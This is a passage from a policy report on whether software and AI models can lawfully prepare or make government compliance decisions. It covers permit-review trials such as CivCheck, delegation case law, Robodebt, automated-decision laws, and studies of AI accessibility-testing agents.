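Reviewers first check whether an application is complete. They had logged 90 reasons for rejecting material in 29 past applications. CivCheck's 34 checks should have caught 55 of these and found 48, or 87 percent. The other 35 concerned requirements that the trial did not include. An applicant who fixed everything CivCheck flagged would have dealt with 53 percent of all 90 reasons.

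CivCheck also flagged a land survey as required in four cases where staff had decided it was unnecessary. In one case, the site had steep slopes, which normally trigger the requirement, but the builder was working only inside an existing basement. A reviewer consulted the city's geotechnical team, which deals with soil and slopes, and waived the survey. Seattle's report treats these cases as errors that further tuning would reduce. But CivCheck had arguably applied the written rule correctly, and only staff had the power to waive it.

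After this first stage, reviewers check the design itself. For 57 applications, they completed their normal review and then looked at CivCheck's results for 1,262 checks. CivCheck's results matched their final decisions in 91.7 percent of the checks. In 6.4 percent, it passed something a reviewer wanted corrected, and in 1.9 percent it flagged something a reviewer accepted.

If those percentages refer to all 1,262 checks, CivCheck missed about 81 corrections. It would have missed more than 6.4 percent of the real faults, because most of the items checked in a decent application are fine. If 200 of the checks involved a real fault, for example, 81 misses would be about 40 percent of them. Reviewers commented on only 86 results, and the report counts the rest as agreements. But the percentages imply about 105 disagreements, so reviewers probably didn't comment on every result they disagreed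 with.

In Seattle, the median application took 54.5 days to pass the completeness stage. The city estimated that the trial's checks would cut this to 29 days, or to 8 days if software could perform every completeness check. Both estimates assume that applicants fix every error the software finds. The report recommends a larger, optional trial that covers only completeness, and applications would still go through the city's normal review.

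Honolulu has gone further by requiring applicants to use CivCheck for eligible residential projects from September 1, 2026, according to the Honolulu Department of Planning and Permitting's *DPP to require CivCheck for eligible residential projects beginning Sept 1*. The department still carries out its official review. Its earlier announcement, *DPP Launches Priority Review to fast-track permits using CivCheck*, gives an average review time of 32.5 days with CivCheck and 73 days without it. Corrections fell from 23.5 per application to 7.7.

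Those averages compare 19 applications with 17 others. Using CivCheck was optional at the time, so more careful applicants may have chosen it. Waits in Honolulu were also falling for other reasons. A Civil Beat analysis in Newsday found that the median wait for a new building permit fell from four months to two and a half after the city launched a separate permit system. The department's guide for applicants, *Getting Started With CivCheck*, repeats the favorable averages without the sample sizes but warns that CivCheck does not guarantee a permit.

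Denver's council voted 10 to 1 to approve a five-year, $4.6 million contract for CivCheck, according to Colorado Politics' *Denver approves $4.6M AI-powered permit review contract* (2026). Councilmember Flor Alvidrez voted against it because of concerns about CivCheck's reliability. Before the vote, a permitting official told a committee that tools in other cities, including Seattle, had achieved "99% alignment with reviewer expectations". Colorado Politics' *Denver considers AI-powered permitting contract* (2026) gives no source for that number, and Seattle's own figures are 87 and 92 percent.

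The same official said that Denver's staff would still provide the final review. Clariti's *City of Denver Selects CivCheck to Improve Permitting Efficiency*, a press release from CivCheck's owner, adds that the city's licensed professionals keep the power to interpret the code. But the city has cut its planning department from 310 budgeted positions to 251, so fewer people may be available for this work.

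These results reveal little about accessibility. Seattle's 67 design checks include hallway width and ramp slope, but they come from its zoning and residential codes, and the list has no accessibility category. A ramp that meets a residential slope rule may still fail an accessibility standard. Los Angeles reviews disabled access separately for apartment and commercial buildings, according to the Los Angeles Department of Building and Safety's *Disabled Access and Accessibility*. Honolulu's tool does not cover commercial projects. Before using AI to check wheelchair access in a new clinic, a city would need to test it on that kind of building.

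### Inherently governmental functions

NIST's phrase "inherent U.S. Government function" resembles a broader federal doctrine about which work agencies may give to contractors. The Office of Federal Procurement Policy, the White House office for purchasing policy, set out the doctrine in Policy Letter 11-01 in 2011. The letter takes its definition from a 1998 law, under which a function is inherently governmental if it is so closely tied to the public interest that federal employees must perform it. The office intended this definition to replace others, including the one in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rules.

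The Congressional Research Service's *Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* identifies two tests in the letter. Under the "nature of the function" test, work that uses a power only governments have, such as arresting someone, is inherently governmental, however little discretion it involves. The "exercise of discretion" test covers choices that commit the government to one course of action when others were open. A contractor may make such a choice only if existing policy limits the options to a specified range and an official approves or regularly oversees the result.

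The laptop decision is inherently governmental under the discretion test because the official can approve, refuse or set conditions, and no policy determines which. Testing whether the laptops encrypt their files requires no such choice. Agencies have long been able to hire contractors to prepare material for officials. An earlier policy letter from 1992, quoted in Nextgov's *'Inherently governmental' defies quick definition* (2010), stated that inherently governmental functions do not normally include gathering information or giving officials advice and recommendations.

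Because the office wrote these tests to limit contractors, people can reasonably disagree about whether they should also limit software. The wording supports applying them to software, since it reserves certain functions for federal employees, and a computer program is not an employee. An agency that buys an AI model may also hand discretion to the vendor without noticing. For example, if the vendor's update caused the model to rate missing encryption as a minor problem, the change could affect dozens of authorizations even though nobody in the government chose it.

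The policy letter already addresses a similar risk from contractors. It requires agencies to give special consideration to using federal employees for work so close to an official's decision that a contractor could interfere with it. The Congressional Research Service adds that agencies must keep enough work in-house to retain knowledge of their own operations. Officials can lose that knowledge by relying on software for years, just as they can by relying on contractors.

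The opposing argument is that a contractor is a separate party with its own interests, while software can be an employee's tool. An official who uses a spreadsheet to calculate a pension is still doing the government's work. On this view, federal employees perform the function if they write the rules, run the program and adopt its results. The discretion test also allows choices within a specified range, as long as officials oversee them.

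The doctrine has limited legal force too. The 1992 letter (National Academies Press copy) presents its definition as policy, not as a legal determination of which functions are inherently governmental. Courts and the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, have their own tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of “Inherently Governmental Function” in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance* notes that agencies might still be able to contract out a function even if a court declared it inherently governmental under a constitutional test. The policy letter also covers only federal agencies, so it does not help someone applying for a permit in Denver.

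The opposing argument is convincing for programs that apply fixed rules federal employees wrote, such as returning unsigned forms. It is much weaker for an AI model whose output depends on factors nobody specified, because the choice still involves discretion and no federal employee has exercised it. An agency could write the two tests into its own AI policy before anyone settles whether the letter already applies.

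### Statements that no official makes

Companies also make formal statements about compliance that no official has to approve. For many products sold in the European Union, the manufacturer must sign an EU declaration of conformity, which states that the product meets the relevant EU laws. By signing, the manufacturer takes responsibility for that statement. The European Accessibility Act requires this declaration for products such as payment terminals and e-readers. The manufacturer assesses its own product, keeps the technical documents and puts the CE mark on the product.

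No public authority has to approve a payment terminal's accessibility before the terminal goes on sale. Market surveillance authorities can inspect it later and order the manufacturer to correct or withdraw it. For some riskier products, such as many medical devices, other EU laws require an independent body to assess the product first, but the manufacturer still signs the declaration of conformity. Software can assemble the test results and fill in the declaration. A signed declaration does not make a terminal lawful if it lacks speech output that the law requires for blind customers.

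A SOC 2 report is an independent accountant's report on a company's controls for security and, if the company chooses, for related matters such as privacy. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria. The company's managers describe their system and assert that its controls meet the criteria. The accountant then tests the controls and gives an opinion. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

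Suppose a cloud company promises to close the accounts of departing employees within a day. For a Type 1 report, the accountant would check that the company had a suitable procedure on a single date, such as June 30. For a Type 2 report, the accountant might pick 25 people who left between January and June and check when the company closed each account. Software can collect those dates, but the accountant is responsible for the opinion in the report.

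A customer that uses a SOC 2 report as evidence must still decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The City of Seattle had to make that kind of decision about CivCheck, and it ran its trial under a risk acceptance agreement, partly because the company had no third-party certifications. CivCheck would have to pass a new security review before a larger trial.

| Decision or statement | Who makes it | What software may prepare | Source of the rule |
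|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting the security risk of a federal system | The authorizing official, a senior government employee | Test results, monitoring data and a draft of the documents | NIST's framework, which Circular A-130 requires agencies to follow |
| Using an outside cloud service in a federal agency | The agency's authorizing official | Machine-readable evidence, such as FedRAMP 20x reports | The same framework |
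| Approving a building permit | City staff | Checks for missing documents and likely code violations | Local building codes and city procedures |
| Making a discretionary choice that commits the federal government | A federal employee | Facts, calculations and options | Policy Letter 11-01, which the White House wrote for contractors |
| Approving an accessibility exception | The responsible official under Section 508, or the head or a designee under Title II | Cost figures, test findings and a draft form | The Section 508 standards and section 35.204 |
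| Declaring that a product meets EU law | The manufacturer | Test results, technical documents and a draft declaration | EU product laws, including the European Accessibility Act |
| Giving an opinion in a SOC 2 report | An independent accountant | Records showing whether controls worked | Professional standards, and often a customer's contract |

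## Can an official lawfully leave the decision to software?

Section 35.204 lets the head of the city hand the decision about the water bill form to a designee. Suppose the city manager names an AI model as that designee, or names the finance director, who then lets the model decide. The argument that neither arrangement is lawful has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The law gives the power to an office holder or a designee.
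2. A designee must be able to hold the power and answer for its use.
3. Software can do neither.
4. Therefore, software cannot make the decision unless a statute allows it.

No American court seems to have ruled on this argument in an accessibility case. The best guides are older judgments about passing powers from one person to another, and a few newer foreign judgments about computers.

The first premise is true of Title II, and of Section 508 if the General Services Administration is right that the responsible official must make the decision as well as document it. It is not true of the European and British accessibility laws, which place the duty on the public body as a whole. A French town that wanted software to assess its burden would have to check French rules on how towns make decisions.

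### Handing a power to someone else

The second premise comes from the law of delegation. The best-known British case, *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), began when the wartime government took over a factory. According to EPFL's summary, regulations from 1939 gave this power to the Commissioners of Works, and the minister of works could exercise it. The owners argued that the decision was invalid because a civil servant had made it.

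Lord Greene, the judge, disagreed. He reasoned that ministers have too many powers to use each one personally, so "responsible officials of the department" normally exercise them under the minister's authority (quoted by Landmark Chambers, a group of barristers). The official's decision counts as the minister's own, and the minister answers to Parliament for it.

Part of this reasoning could also support automation, because a minister could answer to Parliament for a computer program. But Lord Greene expected the minister to choose an official senior enough to do the work competently, and to answer for a bad choice. In an extract in the case note *Ministers May Act through Civil Servants*, he limited the courts to checking that the power covered the action and that officials used it in good faith, so a lot depended on who made the decision.

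Ministers cannot delegate some powers, even to another minister. In 2020, the UK Supreme Court ruled that a 1973 order detaining the Irish republican politician Gerry Adams was invalid because a junior minister had made it and the law required the Secretary of State to decide personally. British councils delegate under the Local Government Act 1972, which lets them pass functions to a committee, an officer or another council but does not list software.

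Under American federal law, officials may pass a power to their subordinates unless there is evidence that Congress intended otherwise, but they may pass it to outsiders only if there is evidence that Congress allowed it. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this distinction in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004). The law in that case required the Commission to decide which parts of their networks established telephone companies must share with new competitors. The Commission had let state regulators make much of that decision, market by market, and the court struck this down.

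The judges gave accountability as a reason. An agency clearly remains responsible for what its subordinates decide, but when an outsider decides, the public may not know whom to hold responsible, and the outsider may pursue its own goals. Stephenson (2023), in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves*, credits the judgment with bringing order to earlier case law that he had found a confusing mess as a young law clerk.

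The court did not discuss software, which is neither a subordinate official nor an outside organization. But an AI model that the city licenses resembles an outside organization, because its vendor controls how it behaves.

The court also said that an agency may use outsiders to gather facts. For example, one federal agency hired a contractor to survey treatment centers but made the certification decision itself. An agency may also ask outsiders for advice, but it may not "rubber-stamp" their decisions, and a vague claim to have the last word does not make that lawful. The Commission, for instance, had allowed companies to ask it to review a state's decision but had not promised to respond.

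By the same reasoning, the city could let a model collect cost figures and recommend an answer. But a policy that "the finance director may review any result" would not make the model's results the director's decisions. The judgment covers only federal agencies, though. State law and the city's charter govern what city officials may delegate, and state courts have often let public bodies delegate routine tasks more freely than discretionary ones.

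### Does a decision need a human mind?

The Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) inadvertently tests the third premise. Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. Ian Celantano, the officer handling the request, agreed that Pintarich could pay the tax in a lump sum while the office considered whether to cancel the interest.

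Celantano typed some details into a template, and the computer system produced a letter that he did not read before it went out. According to the letter, the office would accept A$839,115.43 as a "payout figure" that included interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed money and paid on time. The office later asked him for the remaining interest.

All three judges thought the natural reading of the letter was the one Pintarich had relied on, but he lost by two to one. The majority held that a decision to cancel the interest needed both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act expressing it. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, and he mistakenly thought he lacked the authority to cancel that much. The letter therefore expressed a decision that nobody had made. The majority accepted that this might seem unfair but thought such cases would be rare.

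Justice Kerr, who dissented, doubted they would be rare. He thought the expectation that a human mental process comes before a decision was rapidly becoming outdated. He would have asked whether the letter resulted from the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. Otherwise, he warned, officials could disown a letter by saying they had meant something else. Pintarich's bank had also relied on the letter.

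The High Court refused to hear an appeal in October 2018 (The Tax Institute, 2018), so the majority's ruling stands. Accountants Daily reports that the system did not let the officer customize the letter's text or interest calculation. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, asks whether traditional legal doctrines still suit automated administration.

*Pintarich* leaves open whether a computer can ever make a decision. Nobody claimed that the template had weighed the request, and the majority accepted that their general test might not suit every issue. The test favored the tax office over the taxpayer. If a city's chatbot promised a blind resident accessible bills, the same approach could let the city withdraw the promise because no employee had considered it. Residents would be better off if agencies had to honor the letters they send and a person had to make any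 decision against a resident.

Software cannot be held accountable for a decision, but a supporter of automation can argue that software never needs to hold the power to decide, because an official can exercise that power through it. An official who writes a rule and has a program apply it has arguably made each resulting decision.

American law gives this reply some support. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the Supreme Court let the Social Security agency use a published grid to decide whether suitable jobs existed for a person of a given age, education, work experience and physical ability. Claimants could still present evidence about their own condition. A program could apply such a grid without exercising any discretion.

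The reply doesn't work well for the water bill form, because no rule determines whether a given cost is an undue burden. If an AI model weighed the city's resources, it would be making a judgement that no official had made in advance. The third premise therefore holds for this kind of decision, but not for decisions that follow fixed rules.

### When a score becomes the decision

An official may formally hold the power to decide while software determines the result. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment, after a German credit agency. A lender refused a woman, OQ, a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld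 the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice read this as a prohibition that applies even if the person never invokes it. It also held that an automated credit score counts as a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was low.

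The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not, because lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates it. A public body could create the same gap by buying a risk score from a vendor and having an employee sign whatever decision the score implies.

According to Verfassungsblog (2023), this was the court's first chance to interpret Article 22. A commentary on datenrecht.ch, a legal website, calls the reasoning thin for a ruling with such wide effects. In *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, Lölfing and Boardman describe the ruling as covering scores on which lenders rely heavily, so it may not cover scores that are only one factor among several. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that, on the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data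 protection commissioner published an opinion on what it means for AI systems that prepare decisions for people.

Article 22 probably does not cover most of the decisions discussed here. A program that compares a town's budget with the cost of repairing its website does not evaluate a person or process a resident's personal data. The article could apply if the town's software refused a blind resident's request for an accessible document after analyzing her file. Information about her disability would be health data, which Article 22 protects more strictly. The court's reasoning still carries over to accessibility exceptions, because if the software's output nearly always determines the result, the official has little left to decide.

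### Statutes that let a computer decide

The argument does not rule out statutory exceptions, and a few statutes do let computers decide. Justice Kerr mentioned section 66 of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011, under which a computer program's decision counts as the government agency's. In Britain, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make certain benefit decisions for the Secretary of State if an officer is responsible for operating it.

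These provisions are some evidence that officials could not already leave such decisions to software, since legislatures would otherwise have had less reason to pass them. The evidence isn't conclusive, because legislatures often confirm existing powers to avoid disputes. Both statutes also keep someone answerable. The Australian agency must treat the program's decision as its own, and the British officer is responsible for the computer. Neither the ADA nor Section 508 has such a provision.

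A new Australian bill would take automation much further than registering business names. It would apply to the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for disabled people's support. Barlow, in *Australian bill proposes unprecedented automation of discretionary NDIS decisions amid robodebt concerns*, reports that the bill would let software exercise discretion, make evaluative judgements and form a "state of mind". That last provision seems to directly address the mental process that the *Pintarich* majority required.

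Barlow and the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) both describe the change as major. As Parliament debated the bill in June 2026, UTS argued that the bill lacked crucial safeguards and would narrow the aspects of a person's life that could count in a decision. A statute can settle whether software has the legal power to decide, but disabled people could still lose support because the software ignored a fact.

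### Robodebt

Australia's social security law has for years allowed computers to make decisions, but the scheme known as Robodebt was still unlawful. It ran from 2015 to 2019 and sought to recover benefits that the government believed it had overpaid.

The scheme relied on income averaging. The tax office had a person's income for the year, while the benefits agency calculated payments every fortnight. When the two sets of records did not match and the person did not supply better evidence, the system divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight.

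Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, lost her job, and received A$500 a fortnight in benefits from January to June. She reported everything correctly and owed nothing. She earned A$26,000 over the year, so averaging would assign A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had no work. If that income would have reduced her benefit to zero, the system would calculate a debt of A$6,500. To disprove the debt, she might have to find payslips from several years earlier.

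Averaging is accurate for someone with a steady wage all year. Many people on benefits have irregular work, so the government used the method on the group for whom it was least reliable. Staff had previously done more to check such mismatches, for example by asking employers for payroll records, but the automated scheme left much of that work to the people who received the demands.

In 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaged income alone could not establish one woman's debt. When Justice Murphy approved a settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In July 2023, a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, also found the scheme unlawful. It reported that government lawyers had raised doubts about averaging in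 2014, before the scheme began.

Robodebt supports requiring a lawful rule inside the program and real evidence before anyone claims a debt. It gives weaker support to the claim that people must make such decisions, though campaigners often cite it as proof. Ministers and senior officials chose averaging, and an officer told to apply it to each file might have produced many of the same false debts more slowly. But a person who had to sign each demand could at least have noticed that the woman had no job in January. The automated scheme removed many of the opportunities to notice such errors and repeated one bad assumption hundreds of thousands of times.

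### The current rules

The commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. According to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, the government accepted the commission's 56 recommendations, at least in principle, but promised only to consider these two. In August 2025, Andrew Wilkie (2025), an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on social security decisions. On September 7, 2026, another independent introduced a broader bill, described in Kate Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). It would require transparency, human oversight and rights of review, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. A news report posted by Kate Chaney (2026) says the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is still consulting on its own framework.

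Australian agencies keep introducing automated tools. In November 2025, the government required the use of a tool that classifies older people's eligibility for care funding from data that human assessors collect. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, confirmed in April 2026 that the office was investigating complaints about the tool, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) claims that even a successful review leads only to another assessment, after which the tool decides again. If that is right, nobody can change the tool's result, although a reviewer can question the data it used.

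Britain loosened its rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaces Article 22 in the British version of the GDPR. Organizations may generally make significant decisions by software alone if they provide safeguards, though stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records. The Act treats a decision as fully automated when it has no "meaningful human involvement", so a decision that an employee signs without reading would probably still count as fully automated. A British council that met these rules would still need a legal power to let software decide, and the 1972 Act does not provide one.

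Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a binding policy for federal departments, makes the human role depend on a system's impact level. A department sets that level, from I to IV, by scoring the system's likely effects on people's rights, health and finances and considering how reversible they are. The United States has no general federal counterpart to any of these rules.

| Place | Main rule | When software may decide alone | What the affected person can ask for |
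|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | GDPR, Article 22 | When a contract makes it necessary, a law with safeguards authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents | Human intervention and a chance to respond and contest the decision |
| United Kingdom | Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Generally, with safeguards, but under stricter limits for sensitive data | Information about the decision, human intervention, and a chance to respond and contest it |
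| Canada, federal | Directive on Automated Decision-Making | At impact levels I and II; a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV | An explanation and a way to challenge the decision |
| Australia, federal | Separate statutes, with no general framework yet | When the particular statute allows it | Whatever review the particular statute or general administrative law provides |

### What automation gains and loses

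There is a good case for automating a decision when a rule determines the answer. The policy paper *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*, which supports new safeguards, accepts that well-designed automation can make decisions more efficient, consistent and timely. A disabled person whose application waits in a queue for four months goes without help during that time. Two officials may also treat identical applications differently. A program that applies a published rule can also produce a more exact reason than a tired official who picks a standard paragraph.

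Speed matters much less for accessibility exceptions. A city might decide five undue burden claims a year, so saving the finance director an afternoon on each would free up about two and a half working days. Software could save far more time on the thousands of checks that come before those decisions. Consistency is also less useful when the answer should depend on each public body's money and circumstances. If an official misjudges the water department's reserves, the mistake usually affects one service, but a flawed model could repeat it in every city that licenses the product.

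An official who must give reasons has to connect the facts to the result. An AI model can produce a fluent explanation that played no part in how it reached its recommendation. Officials also sometimes invent reasons after they have decided, so the difference between them and the model is one of degree. But a judge or a council can question the official, compare the answers with the file and impose consequences for a false account.

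An official can also respond to a fact that nobody anticipated. A blind resident may explain that she can't pay by telephone because the line is open only during her shifts at a factory that bans phones. The finance director can decide that this makes the telephone a poor alternative for her, even if no field on the form covers it. English courts allow a public body to adopt a policy for using its discretion, but require it to remain willing to listen to someone who argues for an exception.

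A right to contest a decision is useful only if somebody can change the result. Kate Chaney's *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* (2026) argues that people have little capacity to override the new Australian tools. Human review after an automated decision may be enough for a business name, because the applicant learns of a refusal at once and can object. It works less well for an undue burden determination, because residents may never learn that the city made one. This is a good reason to involve the official before the determination takes effect.

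### Considering a draft and signing it unread

In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear". Livestock traders at the Kansas City stockyards had complained that the Secretary of Agriculture set their maximum charges without hearing or reading the evidence. The Court allowed assistants to sift and analyze the evidence, but required the person who made the decision to consider it.

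Suppose a model drafts a statement that replacing the city's payment form would be an undue burden. The finance director checks the figures and finds that the model left out a $40,000 grant. She asks a developer about labeling just the card-number field, learns that it would take an afternoon, and limits the exception to the remaining faults. She has made the decision, even if the model wrote most of the final statement.

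If she instead approved twelve such drafts in four minutes, she would have signed every statement without considering the city's resources, although section 35.204 requires it. Under the *Pintarich* majority's reasoning, she may not have made any decisions. Justice Kerr would probably say that she had made twelve, which a court could set aside. Either way, the city should not be able to rely on her approvals to leave the form unrepaired.

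This would be hard to prove. When the *Morgan* case returned to the Supreme Court in 1941, the justices objected to lawyers questioning the Secretary about how he had reached his decision. American courts now generally allow such questions only when there is strong evidence of bad faith or improper behavior, or when the official left no adequate record. A resident who suspects that the director never read the draft may therefore have to rely on documents, such as a log showing twelve approvals in four minutes.

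Most cases will fall between these two. A director who reads all twelve drafts, agrees with them and changes nothing has probably acted lawfully, since agreement is not proof of neglect. Whether she would notice the missing grant is a separate question, which researchers have studied in experiments on human oversight. Her review also depends on what the model gives her. She can check a draft that lists the budget figures and explains how the model weighed them. If the model returns only "undue burden: 87 percent" and the vendor keeps the weights secret, as SCHUFA did, she has no reasons to consider and would have to work out the answer herself.

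## What can automated and AI accessibility tests establish?

The finance director can judge a draft about the payment form only if the test findings behind it are sound. She needs to know which faults the form has and how likely the testing is to have missed others. Software has become fairly good at finding faults but is still poor at showing that none are left.

### What a rule can check

Suppose the payment page shows a picture of a sample bill with the account number circled. A blind resident needs a text alternative, a short description in the code that her screen reader speaks in place of the picture. A rule-based checker, such as the widely used axe-core, opens the page in a browser and reads the browser's structured list of the page's contents. It applies a fixed rule to each image and, if the image has no text alternative, reports a failure and its location.

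The rule gives the same answer every time, and a developer can confirm the fault in seconds. But the rule would pass "image of bill", which wouldn't tell the resident where to find her account number, just as it would pass "field7" for the card-number field. A developer can also deliberately leave the text empty, which makes a screen reader skip the picture. That is right for a decorative border but wrong for the sample bill, and the code can look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, someone has to look at the picture and read the text around it, which current AI models can often do too.

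Other faults appear only when someone uses the page. *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* (Mishra, Karthik and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a search page with a filter panel. Its code may show that the search box has a name, but not whether a keyboard user who opens the filter can get back to the results.

| What the check needs | Success criteria where this matters | Question on the payment page |
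|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule | Non-text Content; Contrast (Minimum); Name, Role, Value | Does the picture have any text alternative? |
| Interpretation | Non-text Content; Link Purpose; Headings and Labels | Does the text tell the resident where her account number is? |
| Interaction | Keyboard; No Keyboard Trap; Focus Order; Error Identification | Can she reach the "Pay" button with the keyboard alone? |

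Non-text Content appears twice because one criterion can need several kinds of check. A vendor might therefore claim that its checker covers a criterion when the software tests only the easiest part.

Tests of interaction often need interpretation as well. A script can press Tab repeatedly and record that the keyboard focus, which marks the active control, keeps returning to the same place. This might be a keyboard trap, which a user cannot leave without a mouse, or an ordinary group of radio buttons, which can properly keep the focus on the selected option. It is a trap only if no suitable key lets the user move on.

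Rule-based checkers can also report false failures and miss real ones. In *InterA11y*, Zhong, Mallavarapu and colleagues (2026) ran eleven of them on 682 small test cases for ten criteria that often need interaction. On average, 36.4 percent of a checker's reported failures were false alarms, and only axe-core had none. The best combination of rules from all eleven found 33.5 percent of the real failures. The test cases included many unusual situations, so these checkers may do better on ordinary websites.

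### Why the coverage figures disagree

Estimates of how much software can find range from about a sixth to about half, partly because people count different things.

The lowest coverage figures come from counting success criteria. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Thomas Fischer and others, which found that widely used checkers together covered one sixth of the WCAG criteria. They also cite a count in which a checker called WAVE covered 13 of 86 criteria, or 15 percent. These counts weight all criteria equally, whether almost every website fails them or hardly any does. Many of the 86 criteria are also outside the Title II standard, which has 50. If all 13 were among those 50, WAVE would cover 26 percent of the standard's criteria.

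Another way is to count types of issue. A missing text alternative and an unhelpful one are different types under the same criterion. The 33.5 percent for the best combination of rules is close to this kind of figure, because the researchers spread their 682 cases over 72 rules.

Counting every instance gives common faults the most weight. If a site has 70 patches of faint text, 20 unhelpful image descriptions and 10 controls that don't work with a keyboard, a checker that finds only the faint text catches 70 percent of the instances but only one of the three types of fault.

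The results for axe-core in the study by Mishra and colleagues show that an overall detection rate is a poor guide to whether a tool will catch a particular failure. Experts had reported failures in 78 pairings of a web page with a criterion, and axe-core found 28 of them, or 36 percent. But 16 of those 28 concerned a single criterion, Name, Role, Value, which the unnamed card-number field on the city's form also fails. Axe-core found at least one failure under only 5 of the 15 criteria that had any, and it found none of the 10 keyboard failures. It would very probably catch the unnamed field but very probably miss a keyboard trap in the date menu.

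### What AI agents can now detect

Many earlier AI checkers had a model judge a page's accessibility from its code, and sometimes a screenshot. An agent can also press keys, open menus and examine what changes. Two studies from 2026 measured how much this interaction helps.

Mishra and colleagues built 40 agents, each with instructions for one criterion. The agents address 39 of the 50 criteria in the Title II standard, plus one from WCAG 2.2. The researchers tested them against expert audits of 11 scholarly platforms, such as online libraries of journals, using 250 records that each paired a saved page with a criterion. They counted 172 of these records as passes because the experts had reported no failure.

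Zhong and colleagues built InterA11y, a system that checks ten accessibility criteria. They tested it on 197 elements, such as images and buttons, from saved copies of 54 real web pages. Accessibility experts and the researchers had labelled 107 of the elements as failures and 90 as passes. The results below for InterA11y and Browser Use, a general-purpose web agent, are averages over four AI models.

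| Tool | Tested on | Share of failures found | Share of reported failures that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent per criterion | 250 records | 86% | 56% |
| AI model with a screenshot and page structure, but no interaction | The same 250 records | 67% | 61% |
| axe-core | The same 250 records | 36% | 90% |
| InterA11y | 197 elements | 79.0% | 93.1% |
| Browser Use | The same 197 elements | 36.0% | 75.6% |

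On the 197 elements, 97.6 percent of axe-core's reports were correct, a slightly higher share than InterA11y's. The best of the earlier AI checkers found 44.4 percent of the failures.

Software can now judge image descriptions and find keyboard traps. InterA11y found nearly all the failures involving text alternatives and link purpose. The agents built by Mishra and colleagues found 9 of the 10 keyboard failures, while axe-core and the AI model that could not interact with the page found none. Interaction didn't help with contrast, where the agents found 3 of 5 failures and the model working from a screenshot found 4.

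InterA11y did worse on the failures that matter most once a resident starts typing in a payment form. It found 52.7 percent of keyboard and focus failures and half of the failures involving cues and feedback, such as error messages. The two studies also counted successes differently. In the study with 250 records, an agent got credit for reporting any failure of the right criterion on the right page, even if the expert's report had identified a different image. InterA11y got credit only if it was right about a particular element.

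The 40 agents reported 120 failures, of which 53 were apparent false alarms because the expert audits did not list them. The researchers thought 27 of the 53 might be real faults that the audits had omitted, but nobody independent has checked. If all 27 are real, 78 percent of the agents' reports were correct, rather than 56 percent.

InterA11y's 93.1 percent also may not hold for websites with fewer faults, because more than half of the elements in its test were faulty. Its results imply that it wrongly flagged about 7 percent of the sound ones. Suppose a website has 1,000 elements and only 50 are faulty. At the same rates, InterA11y would find about 40 of the faulty elements and wrongly flag about 66 sound ones. Someone would have to check all 106 reports, and fewer than four in ten would be correct.

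Both studies used saved copies of pages, which can't reproduce everything a live service does. A saved payment form cannot contact a bank, so neither study shows whether an agent would notice that a screen reader stays silent when the bank rejects a card. Mishra and colleagues had no agents for 11 of the Title II criteria, including Error Identification and Status Messages. For 25 of the 40 criteria they included, the sample contained no reported failures, so the agents' detection rate on those criteria is unknown. They had also used most of the pages while improving their tools. On the other five pages, the agents found 14 of 15 failures, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

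An agent may give different answers when it repeats the same test. When Mishra and colleagues ran their agents twice with the same model, GPT-5.5, the agents found 66 failures the first time and 69 the second, and 9 of the 250 verdicts changed. With earlier AI checkers, the share of false alarms varied by up to 26.5 percentage points depending on the model. InterA11y reduced this range to about 2 points on real pages. A city that buys an AI checker should still ask for new test results when the vendor switches models.

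Better instructions and better evidence both contributed to InterA11y's results. On the 682 test cases, detailed instructions for each criterion raised an earlier checker's detection rate from 31.0 to 64.2 percent. Letting the agent also gather evidence with browser tools mainly reduced false alarms, from 26.7 to 9.4 percent of the failures it reported.

The computing cost is low. One GPT-5.5 run cost about $64 for 250 records, or 26 cents each. At that rate, testing a three-page payment process against 40 criteria would cost about $31. Neither study measured how long people would need to verify the results.

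### Repairs and older evidence

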